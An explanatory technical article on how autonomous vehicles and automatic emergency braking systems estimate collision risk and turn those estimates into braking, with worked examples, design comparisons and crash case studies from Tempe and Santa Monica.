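# False danger signals and false safe predictions in autonomous vehicle braking and collision avoidance

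## Risk predictions and the two ways they can be wrong

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars, carry software called a risk predictor, which estimates whether or when the vehicle will hit something, or how likely a collision is. Other software, the planner, chooses the vehicle's path and speed from what the vehicle perceives and predicts. The estimated risk partly determines whether it brakes, steers or carries on. The most widespread use of these estimates is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. The European Union has required AEB in newly registered cars since July 2024 (Betschinske and Peters, 2025, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*). In the United States, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the electronic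 Code of Federal Regulations, sets performance requirements for light vehicles built from September 2029. Litigation and a regulatory freeze have made it uncertain whether that rule will take effect on time and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

The risk estimate can be too low or too high. A false safe prediction is a low estimate when a hazard is present, and it can lead the vehicle to brake late or not at all. A false danger signal is a high estimate when no hazard calls for braking. It can make the vehicle brake needlessly, which drivers often call phantom braking, and a vehicle behind may run into it.

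### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. Forty metres ahead, an adult steps off the kerb and walks at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's path, which is 4 m away from her. (The walking speed and the 4 m come from one of the pedestrian tests in the US standard.) If neither changes speed, they will both reach that point after 2.9 seconds and collide.

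A public crash investigation describes in detail how a real system processed such a scene. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the car's design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. When these sensors detected an object, the software tracked it, calculated its heading and velocity, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

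The software then predicted the object's trajectory, or where it would be over the following seconds. It generated several possible paths from the goal typical of the object's class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it. If the software classified an object as a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, it generally assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner adjusted speed or steering gently where it could, and used a separate emergency procedure when gentle changes would not be enough.

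Mistakes in one step carry into the next. Uber's software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other" and treated them as static. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. If such a system classified a pedestrian at the kerb as "other", it would therefore treat her as a stationary object, irrelevant to the car until she was in its path.

AEB uses a shorter version of the same chain. Betschinske and Peters built a simplified AEB with four modules. Object detection covers road users within 200 m in a 60-degree field of view. Trajectory prediction extends their current motion up to five seconds ahead, collision detection checks whether the predicted outlines touch, and collision assessment sets the timing and force of braking. A predicted collision reaches the assessment module only if it persists across consecutive frames for more than 0.3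 seconds. This check filters out momentary glitches but adds a short delay.

### Forms of the estimate

The oldest and simplest measure in common use is time to collision (TTC), which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) credits to Hayward in 1972:

TTC = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the object ahead)

The pedestrian in the example has no speed along the road, so when she steps off the kerb the TTC is 40 m ÷ 13.9 m/s, or 2.9 seconds. The formula assumes that both parties keep their current velocity. It gives a value only while the gap is closing, a condition that *AgentDrive* (2026) includes in its definition. A car following five metres behind another at the same speed therefore has no finite TTC, even though the gap would become dangerous if the car in front braked.

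The simplified AEB of Betschinske and Peters brakes moderately when TTC falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds, thresholds taken from an early commercial system introduced in 2009. In the example, at 1.6 seconds the car is 22 m away and the pedestrian is 2.2 m from the middle of its path. That is more than a metre clear of the side of a car 1.8 m wide, and she could still stop. At 0.6 seconds she has just come in front of the bumper, and the car is 8 m away. The Tempe police found that the Uber test car could brake at 0.92 g on the road where it crashed, and at that rate a car needs nearly 11 m to stop from 50 km/h. To prevent contact, the car therefore has to brake before the pedestrian is in its way, based on a prediction that she will keep walking.

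A probability of collision makes that guess explicit. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probability distribution over the other road user's position and heading, and adds up the part in which the car and the road user would overlap. The software's best guess might be that the pedestrian will stop one metre short of the car's side. If the error in that guess follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the chance that she ends up in the car's way is about 0.04 percent. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the same best guess gives a chance of about 16 percent.

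Tolksdorf and colleagues reserve the word "risk" for the expected severity of a collision:

R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz

Here z is a possible state of the two road users (positions, headings, speeds), p(z) is its probability density, and s(z) is the severity of the collision in that state. The integral runs over all states in which they collide. Because the other road user's position is uncertain, R is typically above zero even for a near miss. A planner that limits or minimises R will therefore keep a greater distance when the position is more uncertain or a collision would do more harm.

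Some systems predict collisions without an explicit geometric calculation. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on dashcam video to output the probability that the filming car will be in a collision within a set time horizon. The restriction to the filming car matters because a network trained on other vehicles' crashes can raise an alarm over an accident two lanes away. In one older video collection used for this kind of training, 150 of the 163 crashes kept after review did not involve the filming car.

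Other systems give a yes-or-no answer by checking whether two predicted paths cross. The test in *BLInD* (2026) sweeps the vehicle's outline along its predicted path and checks whether it overlaps anything else. This requires predicting the vehicle's own movement, which in a human-driven car means predicting what the driver intends. If the system simply extrapolates the current curve, a driver who is about to straighten out of a bend may appear to be heading for the people on the pavement.

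Some vehicles also estimate how serious an impact would be. In May 2024 an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists several conditions that together lead to such a crash, one of which is that the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score". A vehicle needs some estimate like this to drive through a floating plastic bag, but a low score for a solid object is a false safe prediction even when the sensors have located the object correctly.

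### Four outcomes and their blurred edges

Engineers usually sort the behaviour of a braking system by whether a hazard called for braking and whether the vehicle braked.

| | Vehicle brakes | Vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard calls for braking | Correct braking (true positive) | Missed hazard (false negative) |
| No hazard calls for braking | Needless braking (false positive) | Vehicle rightly carries on (true negative) |

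The table classifies what the vehicle did, whereas false safe predictions and false danger signals are errors in the risk estimate behind the action. A false safe prediction is the usual cause of a missed hazard, but a vehicle can also miss a hazard that its software rated correctly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns robotaxis that might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

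It is harder to define when a situation "calls for braking". Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in the literature. Braking is required when the driver would want it, when an objective measure of danger is high enough (though no such measure is generally accepted), or, most strictly, only when a collision would otherwise be inevitable. The number of errors depends on which definition is used. *HABIT* (2025), a set of simulated tests with pedestrians, counts braking as false if no pedestrian crosses. Under that rule, a car makes an error if it slows for someone who steps to the edge of the kerb but decides not to cross, though many drivers would call that prudent.

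Betschinske and Peters measured some of this disagreement. They ran a simplified AEB on drone recordings of real traffic and collected the moments when it would have braked. Three automotive engineers reviewed 204 of these events and all gave the same overall rating in 73 percent of them. A rule classified 36 of the events as correct and 168 as false, based on whether a collision would have followed if the driver had not slowed down. We can infer little from that ratio about cars on sale, because Betschinske and Peters built their AEB to be simple and did not tune it for performance. In 15 of the events that the rule classified as false, at least one engineer was neutral or disagreed. All 15 involved a close pass by a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user.

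The engineers also doubted 18 events that the rule classified as correct. In these events, the driver was still accelerating or had just begun to brake lightly, and a very small change of speed would have avoided the collision. Correct warnings that drivers find unnecessary are typically of this kind. The danger was real under the stated assumptions, but the driver was probably about to deal with it. Such interventions may annoy people as much as phantom braking does, and a driver's complaint alone is not enough to distinguish them from false danger signals.

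An estimate can also be right about the hazard but wrong in its timing or confidence. A late estimate identifies the hazard when little can be done about it. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a method that treats a crossing pedestrian 0.4 m wide as urgent only when the gap is already small. There is no fixed point at which an estimate becomes too late. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to mark, in videos of 726 collisions, when they would have acted. The median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90 percent of the alerts fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds.

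An overconfident estimate has too narrow a spread. In the kerb example, software that assumes an error of 0.3 m when the true error is 1 m will calculate a collision probability of 0.04 percent instead of 16 percent, and a planner with a braking threshold of, say, 5 percent will not brake. Overconfidence can also make a weak sign of danger look like a near certainty.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it can be to apply these distinctions. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had come out between stopped cars near a school, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's software detected the child as soon as she began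 to emerge and that the car had braked to under 6 mph at contact. If that is right, the risk estimate was correct once the child was visible, but too little time remained to avoid hitting her. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area (NHTSA, 2026). If those surroundings were themselves the hazard, the risk estimate may have been too low well before the child appeared.

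### From a wrong estimate to a collision

An error in the risk estimate does not always cause a collision. The planner may already have slowed the car for another reason, or it may discard a false danger signal that fails the persistence check. A false safe prediction that the software corrects two seconds later is harmless at 60 m but may be fatal at 20 m. Needless braking inconveniences passengers on an empty road but can injure them if a lorry is following closely. Estimating how often each type of error causes harm, and how severe the harm is, requires a separate calculation.

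The errors begin at different points in the chain. Some are sensor artefacts, such as a strong radar echo from harmless metal. The eCFR standard includes a test for this, in which a car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and another in which the car drives through a 4.5 m gap between two parked vehicles. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking in either test. Other errors come from misclassification. The NTSB found that the Uber car's software alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" for the woman in Tempe and never classified her as a pedestrian. The system's designers had also wrongly assumed how people behave, making no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

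Finally, someone may deceive the system on purpose. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) distinguishes between attacks that make a vehicle predict a collision that will not happen and attacks that hide an upcoming collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines a simpler effect, in which the software briefly loses track of a vehicle ahead and treats it as a new object when it reappears.

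Better sensors would prevent only some of these errors. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) analysed four planners that use neural networks to turn sensor data into a driving path. On recorded driving, the planner had detected the object involved in 71 to 85 percent of the collision samples. In those cases, the error presumably occurred later, when the planner predicted movement or chose a path.

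### Who has to act when the system is wrong

The same wrong estimate has different consequences in different kinds of vehicle because people have different duties in each. AEB is a backstop for a human driver. The US standard's stated purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers do not brake or brake too weakly. If AEB misses the pedestrian, the driver is in the same position as a driver without AEB and should already have been braking.

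Driver assistance goes further and controls speed or steering for long stretches while a human remains responsible. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the common form, Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, where the system controls both. The driver must watch the road continually and be ready to steer, brake or accelerate at any time. If the system makes a false safe prediction, the driver has to catch it, but may have stopped paying attention after some minutes with nothing to do.

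An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task under set conditions, as in a robotaxi. At Level 4, the level Waymo assigns to its cars, no driver has to take over, and the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Waymo employs remote staff, but the NTSB defines their role as giving information or advice. After the Santa Monica collision, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Test vehicles mix automated driving with human supervision. The Uber car in Tempe had an ADS that performed every driving task, but the company relied on an employee in the driver's seat to intervene in emergencies.

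When an ADS with no one at the wheel makes a false safe prediction, only the vehicle's other software or the pedestrian can still prevent the collision. If any of these systems brakes when there is no hazard, avoiding a rear-end collision depends largely on the driver behind, who has had no warning.

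## How planning software turns a risk prediction into braking

A risk estimate affects braking only through a rule in the planning software. Published designs use five main kinds of rule, and many vehicles combine several of them. The same wrong estimate can cause an emergency stop under one rule but be harmless under another.

### Warning first, then braking in stages

AEB systems typically compare the estimate with a series of thresholds. In MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a design example for engineers, the thresholds come from the time the car would need to stop:

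stopping time = speed ÷ deceleration

Gentle braking takes longer to stop a car, so it has to begin earlier. The system warns the driver when TTC falls below the driver's reaction time plus the stopping time. If the driver does not respond, the system applies light, then firmer, then full braking as TTC falls below the stopping time for each level.

If the three levels are 4, 6 and 9 m/s², the thresholds at 50 km/h are 3.5, 2.3 and 1.5 seconds. When the pedestrian in the kerb example steps off, TTC is 2.9 seconds. If the software immediately predicts that she will cross, light braking begins and stops the car in 24 m, well short of her. If a false safe prediction lasts until the car is 15 m away, TTC is 1.1 seconds and the car goes straight to full braking. It needs 10.7 m to stop, so a further delay of just over 0.3 seconds would lead to a collision.

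Braking in stages also reduces the effect of false danger signals, but only distant ones. A phantom object 45 m ahead causes light braking, which the system can release when the object disappears, while one 15 m ahead causes full braking, as a real pedestrian at that distance would.

*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the stages by distance and adds emergency steering for when the car has too little room to brake. If the software finds no way around the obstacle, it brakes as hard as it can. In such a system, a false danger signal at close range could make the car swerve as well as brake.

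### Choosing the path with the lowest cost

The planner in an automated vehicle usually generates several candidate paths, gives each a penalty score and chooses the one with the lowest score. In the simplest case, the only candidates are continuing and braking. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the collision probability p for continuing, and 10 for braking, to account for the delay, the discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind. The vehicle then brakes when p exceeds 0.1.

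| True p | Reported p | Calculated cost of carrying on | Choice | True expected cost of that choice | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 | Carry on | 60 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 | Brake | 10 | 1 |

The false safe prediction leads to a penalty 50 higher than the better choice would, and the false danger signal leads to one 9 higher. The first increase is larger because of the penalties chosen for the example. An error that does not move the predicted risk across the 0.1 threshold does not change the braking decision. For example, the vehicle still brakes if a true risk of 0.6 is reported as 0.2.

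Real planners weigh several aims. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that chooses between paths proposed by a rule-based planner and a neural-network planner. Each path receives scores between 0 and 1 for time to collision (weight 7), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). The system takes the weighted average and multiplies it by further scores, which fall if the car would collide, leave the road, drive against traffic or stand still.

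Leaving those multipliers aside, suppose one path keeps full speed and another makes 40 percent less progress. On a clear road, the faster path scores 1 and the slower one 0.86. Now suppose the system detects a phantom object that the faster path would reach in 1.5 seconds and the slower path would avoid. Because the system measures time to collision (TTC) against a three-second horizon, the faster path's TTC score halves and its total drops to 0.75, so the system chooses the slower path. The false danger signal causes a mild slowdown, whereas a threshold might have caused a hard stop.

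In *Mosaic*'s cost function, even a complete overlap with a static obstacle only halves a path's score, so the planner could in principle choose a colliding path if every alternative scored lower. This is one reason to combine cost-based choice with a rule that excludes some paths outright.

### Rejecting paths above a collision probability

A chance constraint is such a rule. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) states it for vehicles in traffic. In simplified form:

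P(collision) ≤ ε

The planner discards every path whose collision probability exceeds the limit ε, however much time the path would save. A false safe prediction lets a dangerous path through, while a false danger signal makes the planner discard a safe one. Losing a safe path does little harm while others remain, but if the planner discards them all, the vehicle has to stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) criticises strict no-collision planners for halting the vehicle in this way.

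The limit is meaningful only if the probabilities are right. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested what happens when they are wrong. They sent a simulated wheeled robot down a corridor among walking pedestrians and altered the uncertainty its planner received about the robot's own position and where the pedestrians would go. In the most crowded corridor, with both uncertainties set too low, the planner estimated an average collision risk of 0.09 percent, but the robot was in collision with someone, by the simulation's definition, in 4.8 percent of time steps.

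When Serfling and colleagues instead exaggerated the uncertainty about the pedestrians, the robot became more cautious. It reached its goal in 95 percent of runs rather than 88 percent, but took 57 seconds rather than 47. When they exaggerated both uncertainties, the robot sped up and its success rate fell to 67 percent.

They attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose, for example, that the software's best guess places a pedestrian in the middle of the space that a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is about to occupy. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction, the chance that the pedestrian is in that space is 62 percent. With a standard deviation of 6 m, it is 3.5 percent, because most of the probability lies outside that space. A planner with a limit of 5 percent would reject the path in the first case and accept it in the second, even though it is less certain where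 the pedestrian is.

The experiment is hard to interpret. The lowest success rate, 47 percent, came from overstating the uncertainty about the robot's position while understating the uncertainty about the pedestrians. The paper also gives the limit as 5 percent in one equation and 95 percent in another, so it is unclear how often the planner rejected a path outright and how often it only penalized the path for risk.

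### Keeping a fixed safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids probabilities altogether. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Its best-known part is a minimum following distance, which *VLM-CASE* (2026) writes out in full before adding a margin of its own:

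d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_L² ÷ 2b_L

Here v is the speed of the following car and v_L is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes at up to b_L, while the follower accelerates at up to a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at b. The follower needs the distance d to avoid a collision in that case. According to Mobileye's *RSS Explained*, an automated car that is closer than this must brake until it has restored a safe distance. RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the car is too close in both directions. A car passing a row of parked vehicles therefore does not need to brake for them, as long as it measures their sideways position correctly.

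The *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* module in Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a simpler version that leaves out the acceleration during the response time and adds a fixed 2 m. The default response time is one second, and the default deceleration is 3 m/s² for both vehicles. When both travel at 50 km/h, the two braking distances cancel out and the minimum gap is 15.9 m. If the obstacle is stationary, the minimum gap is 48 m.

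Suppose a car follows another at a distance of 20 m, both at 50 km/h. If the software mistakes the car ahead for a stationary object, the rule's minimum distance rises from 15.9 m to 48 m and the follower brakes needlessly. If the software instead reads a stopped car as moving at 50 km/h, the rule lets the follower get as close as 15.9 m before braking. The follower would then have less than 0.4 seconds to react, even if it could brake at a full 9 m/s².

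*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the lengthwise rule do not collide, but the proof covers a mathematical model in which the measurements are correct. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, made a similar reservation in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), saying that after an accident a company would only have to show that there had been no "sensing mistake". *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that setting sensing errors aside leaves out a large part of the problem, because RSS cannot ensure that a car will not hit the one ahead if its sensors do not detect it.

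*ScenePilot* (2026) points out that the distances are also conservative by design. This allows for small measurement errors, but it can also make a car brake in situations that most drivers would consider normal.

### A separate brake or checker

Many designs add a layer that can overrule the planner. In *Mosaic*, a checker examines each proposed path before the cost function can select it. The checker assumes other road users will keep a constant velocity and rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both proposed paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². Le Large and colleagues ran the system on 1,118 simulated scenes built from recorded driving, and the car caused 40 collisions without the checker and 16 with it.

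On inspection, 12 of the 16 were artefacts of the benchmark, such as scenes that began just before an unavoidable crash. The other four came from noise in the perception data and from the constant-velocity forecast. The checker used the same forecast, so it was unlikely to catch them.

A second layer helps less when it shares causes of error with the first. Suppose two layers each miss one hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. If half of each layer's misses come from a common cause, such as a dirty camera that both use, both miss at least one hazard in 200. The second layer then catches at most half of the hazards the first one misses, however good its rules are.

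*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a research vehicle in Munich with a separate emergency braking system. The main software drives using cameras, radar and a roof lidar. The braking system runs on a small computer with its own lidar, mounted low at the front, and receives only the planned path from the main software. It monitors the strip of road that the car's body will pass over, including an area near the bumper that the roof lidar may not cover. If the main software fails to recognise a pedestrian, the braking system can still detect that something is in the way and apply the brakes.

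The planned path is still a shared input, so if it is wrong, the monitor checks the wrong strip of road. Autoware covers this case by calculating a second path from the car's measured speed and rate of turn. That path tends to bend out of the lane and cause unwanted emergency stops, so the developers limit its length. A second layer that can brake independently generally adds its own false danger signals to those of the first.

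Some safety layers respond to faults in the driving system rather than hazards on the road. The safety layer in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) brakes if the driving software outputs an invalid number or the camera stops sending images, and the software cannot override the layer. This does not protect against a false safe prediction that arrives on time and in the right format.

### Devices against false alarms

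Designers use several methods to keep false danger signals from triggering the brakes, but each can also delay or weaken braking for a real hazard.

The most common method is the persistence check, which delays braking until a hazard appears in consecutive scans. The Munich monitor scans ten times a second. If its tracking software has not yet confirmed an object, the monitor brakes only after two consecutive scans show the object in the braking zone. For an object it is already tracking, it calculates the last moment at which braking would still work and requires three consecutive scans at or past that point. One scan without the hazard resets the count. The monitor skips the count if an untracked object is both close and wide enough to block much of the path. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 m during each extra scan, which leaves less room to brake.

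A false object that is detected in frame after frame passes a persistence check. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed one that lasted for 24 frames of recorded driving. The braking required in each frame was only moderate, at 1.46 m/s², but it added up to a speed loss of 17.5 m/s, which is more than the speed of a car in town.

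Filters remove suspect data before the software decides whether to brake. Autoware's emergency brake discards clusters of fewer than ten lidar points and clusters with no point higher than 10 cm, and it uses the median of recent speed estimates so that one bad measurement cannot trigger braking. According to the documentation, the module may fail to react to obstacles close to the ground. By default it also looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h that is 21 m, so the car would begin to brake for a stationary obstacle well inside the 48 m safe distance.

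Other methods let the vehicle brake but limit how hard. The two planners in *Mosaic* originally capped emergency braking at 4.05 m/s², which the benchmark treats as the limit of comfort. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 m to stop, compared with 12 m at 8 m/s². A cap on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, gives passengers and following drivers more time to adjust, but it can also lengthen the stop. If the cap stretches the build-up to full braking to 0.8 seconds, the formula that Chen and colleagues use for braking distance adds the distance the car travels in 0.4 seconds at its original speed, which is 5.6 m at 50 km/h. Uber's test car in Tempe went further and suppressed emergency braking for one second.

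Some planners brake automatically only below a set speed, where a false alarm is less dangerous. The original planners in *Mosaic* checked for an imminent collision only below 5 m/s (18 km/h), and each caused 25 collisions. When Le Large and colleagues replaced this check with their own, which works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s², the totals fell to 17 and 15. They changed the speed limit and the braking force together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

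### Devices against missed hazards

Apart from separate sensors, the main protection against a false safe prediction is to plan for more than one possible future. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 70 percent chance of stopping and a 30 percent chance of walking into the car's path. Software that considers only the more likely future calculates almost no risk, while software that considers both calculates about 30 percent, enough to make the planner in the cost example brake. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* represents the possible futures as a mixture of several bell curves and applies the collision limit to the whole mixture. This protects against a wrong guess between known possibilities, but not when the true future is missing from the list, as it was for the Uber car, whose software did not expect pedestrians away from crosswalks.

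A vehicle can also leave more room when it knows less. *VLM-CASE* uses a model that interprets camera images to rate visibility o and road grip, and adds a margin to the RSS distance:

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

The constants d₀, τ and α set the size of the margin, which falls to zero when visibility is perfect. With d₀ = 2 m, τ = 1 s and α = 1, a car at 50 km/h adds 7.9 m to its following distance when visibility is rated at one half. The rating is itself a prediction, so if the model overestimates visibility in fog, the car adds too little distance.

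Slowing early also reduces the harm of being wrong, since gentle braking for a phantom is less disruptive than an emergency stop.

### End-to-end models and the brakes around them

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and speed commands. Some also output detected objects, but others produce no separate risk estimate that an engineer could inspect or compare with a threshold. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that public evidence of these models' safety consists mainly of benchmark scores and concludes that practical systems will probably need monitors around the model.

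NVIDIA offers driving software that pairs an end-to-end model with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, the full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator".

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to check the model's commands against its own picture of the scene. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places five safety rules between the model and the controls and replaces any command that breaks a rule with the closest permitted one. The rules can correct a model that detects a pedestrian but accelerates anyway. They cannot correct for a pedestrian the model has missed, because the same calculation produces both the command and the picture of the scene used to check it.

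Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, avoided this problem by using exact coordinates from a simulator. Their rules raised a parking model's success rate from 85 to 98 percent. A real car would have to estimate its position, so this improvement is probably close to the best case.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, built a brake with its own detection software. Their end-to-end model plans 2.5 seconds of acceleration and steering from front-camera images. In simulation it often ran into slower or stationary vehicles, and in 64 percent of its frontal collisions the last plan before impact contained no braking at all. The outside brake uses the same camera but a separate, ready-made object detector. It measures the gap to the nearest object in the car's path and calculates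 the deceleration the car needs:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ 2(gap − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × closing speed)

If the result exceeds 3 m/s², the brake overrides the model's planned speed and slows the car at 3 to 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car starts braking about 40 m from a stationary vehicle, which leaves ample room to stop.

The brake would perform much worse in the kerb example because it considers only objects within 1.3 m of the middle of the planned path and does not predict that someone will step into that strip. The pedestrian enters the strip when the car is 13 m away. The brake then needs six measurements, at ten per second, to estimate the closing speed, and by then the car is 6 m away. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car would hit her at about 35 km/h.

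Hiratsuka and colleagues narrowed the strip because the detector's outlines of cars parked at the kerb tended to stick out into the path. They compared settings on recorded runs. A looser version, with a wider strip and only four measurements, would have braked at least a second before impact in 36 of 41 frontal collisions, but it would also have braked needlessly in 38 of 62 runs without an incident. The version they chose would have braked that early in 29 of the collisions and needlessly in 19 of the incident-free runs.

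Across 150 simulated scenes, this brake reduced the average number in which the car caused a collision from 34 to 11. This result may overstate the gain, because Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the brake on the same scenes. In the first of two sets of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The simulator did not count those collisions as the car's fault, so its scoring favoured a brake that intervened readily. Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that this trade-off would be dangerous on real roads.

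## Calculating what each error costs and when to brake

The brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues added to their driving model prevented frontal collisions, but other cars hit the model's car from behind more often. Whether the brake reduces harm overall depends on how often each kind of collision happens and how fast the cars hit each other. School mechanics is enough to calculate the speeds. Comparing the expected harm of braking with that of not braking gives the level of risk at which a car should brake, but the result depends on how accurate the harm estimates are.

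### What a late reaction costs

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary vehicle a distance d ahead. A false safe prediction delays braking by t seconds, in which the car covers a distance vt. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a over the d − vt that remains. Braking over a distance x takes 2ax off the square of the speed, so the car reaches the obstacle at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

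If the expression under the root is zero or less, the car stops in time. The table uses v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), a = 8 m/s² and d = 45 m.

| Delay | Room left to brake | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 25 m | 0 (just stops) |
| 1.1 s | 23 m | 5.7 m/s (20 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | 5 m | 17.9 m/s (64 km/h) |

Increasing the delay from 1 to 1.1 s adds 5.7 m/s to the impact speed, while increasing it from 1.9 to 2 s adds only 0.9 m/s. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and with even a short delay, the collision happens before the car can cover those metres.

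The last-feasible-brake deadline, a term from *Dual Stress* (2026), is the last moment before the car needs more deceleration than its brakes can deliver. *Dual Stress* counts an alarm as usable only if it comes at least 0.1 s before the deadline. According to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), whatever delayed braking past that moment is very probably the cause of the crash, unless somebody steers or the other vehicle brakes hard. If braking starts δ seconds after the deadline, the impact speed is √(2avδ), where a is the braking deceleration and v is the closing speed.

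As a first-order estimate, *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats a speed difference of more than 30 km/h between two vehicles as enough to cause severe or fatal injuries. In the example, the car exceeds that threshold only 0.22 s after the deadline. A single cut-off is crude, and *Will it stop?* (2026) instead relates the remaining speed to the probability of injury at each level of severity.

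Most missed objects would never require hard braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* scores each miss by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. In one recording, a detection system missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s². Across three detection systems on one dataset, 70 to 84 percent of misses required less than 2 m/s², which is comfortable braking. High scores can overstate the danger, because the method checks whether a collision is physically possible and ignores lanes. Among missed cars that scored 4 m/s² or more, about 90 percent were not in the vehicle's path.

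Oboril and colleagues estimated from drone recordings of German motorways that a vehicle spends about 20 percent of its time in situations where a miss could cause a collision. On that basis, a car can have at most one severe miss in 20,000 hours if it is to have no more than one severe crash in 100,000 hours, which is close to the human rate there.

### What needless braking costs

Braking for a false danger signal puts the vehicle behind at risk. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) criticizes an earlier test of automatic emergency braking for checking only whether the braking car avoided the obstacle ahead and leaving out the human driver behind the car.

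Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. The follower takes 1.5 s to react, by which time the lead car has slowed by 12 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 11 m. If the follower then brakes equally hard, the difference in speed stays at 12 m/s (43 km/h), and the cars collide at that relative speed 0.9 s later.

If the lead car instead brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 s, it slows to 14 m/s and carries on. The follower brakes at 4 m/s² and reaches the same speed 3 s after the start, with 12.5 m of gap left.

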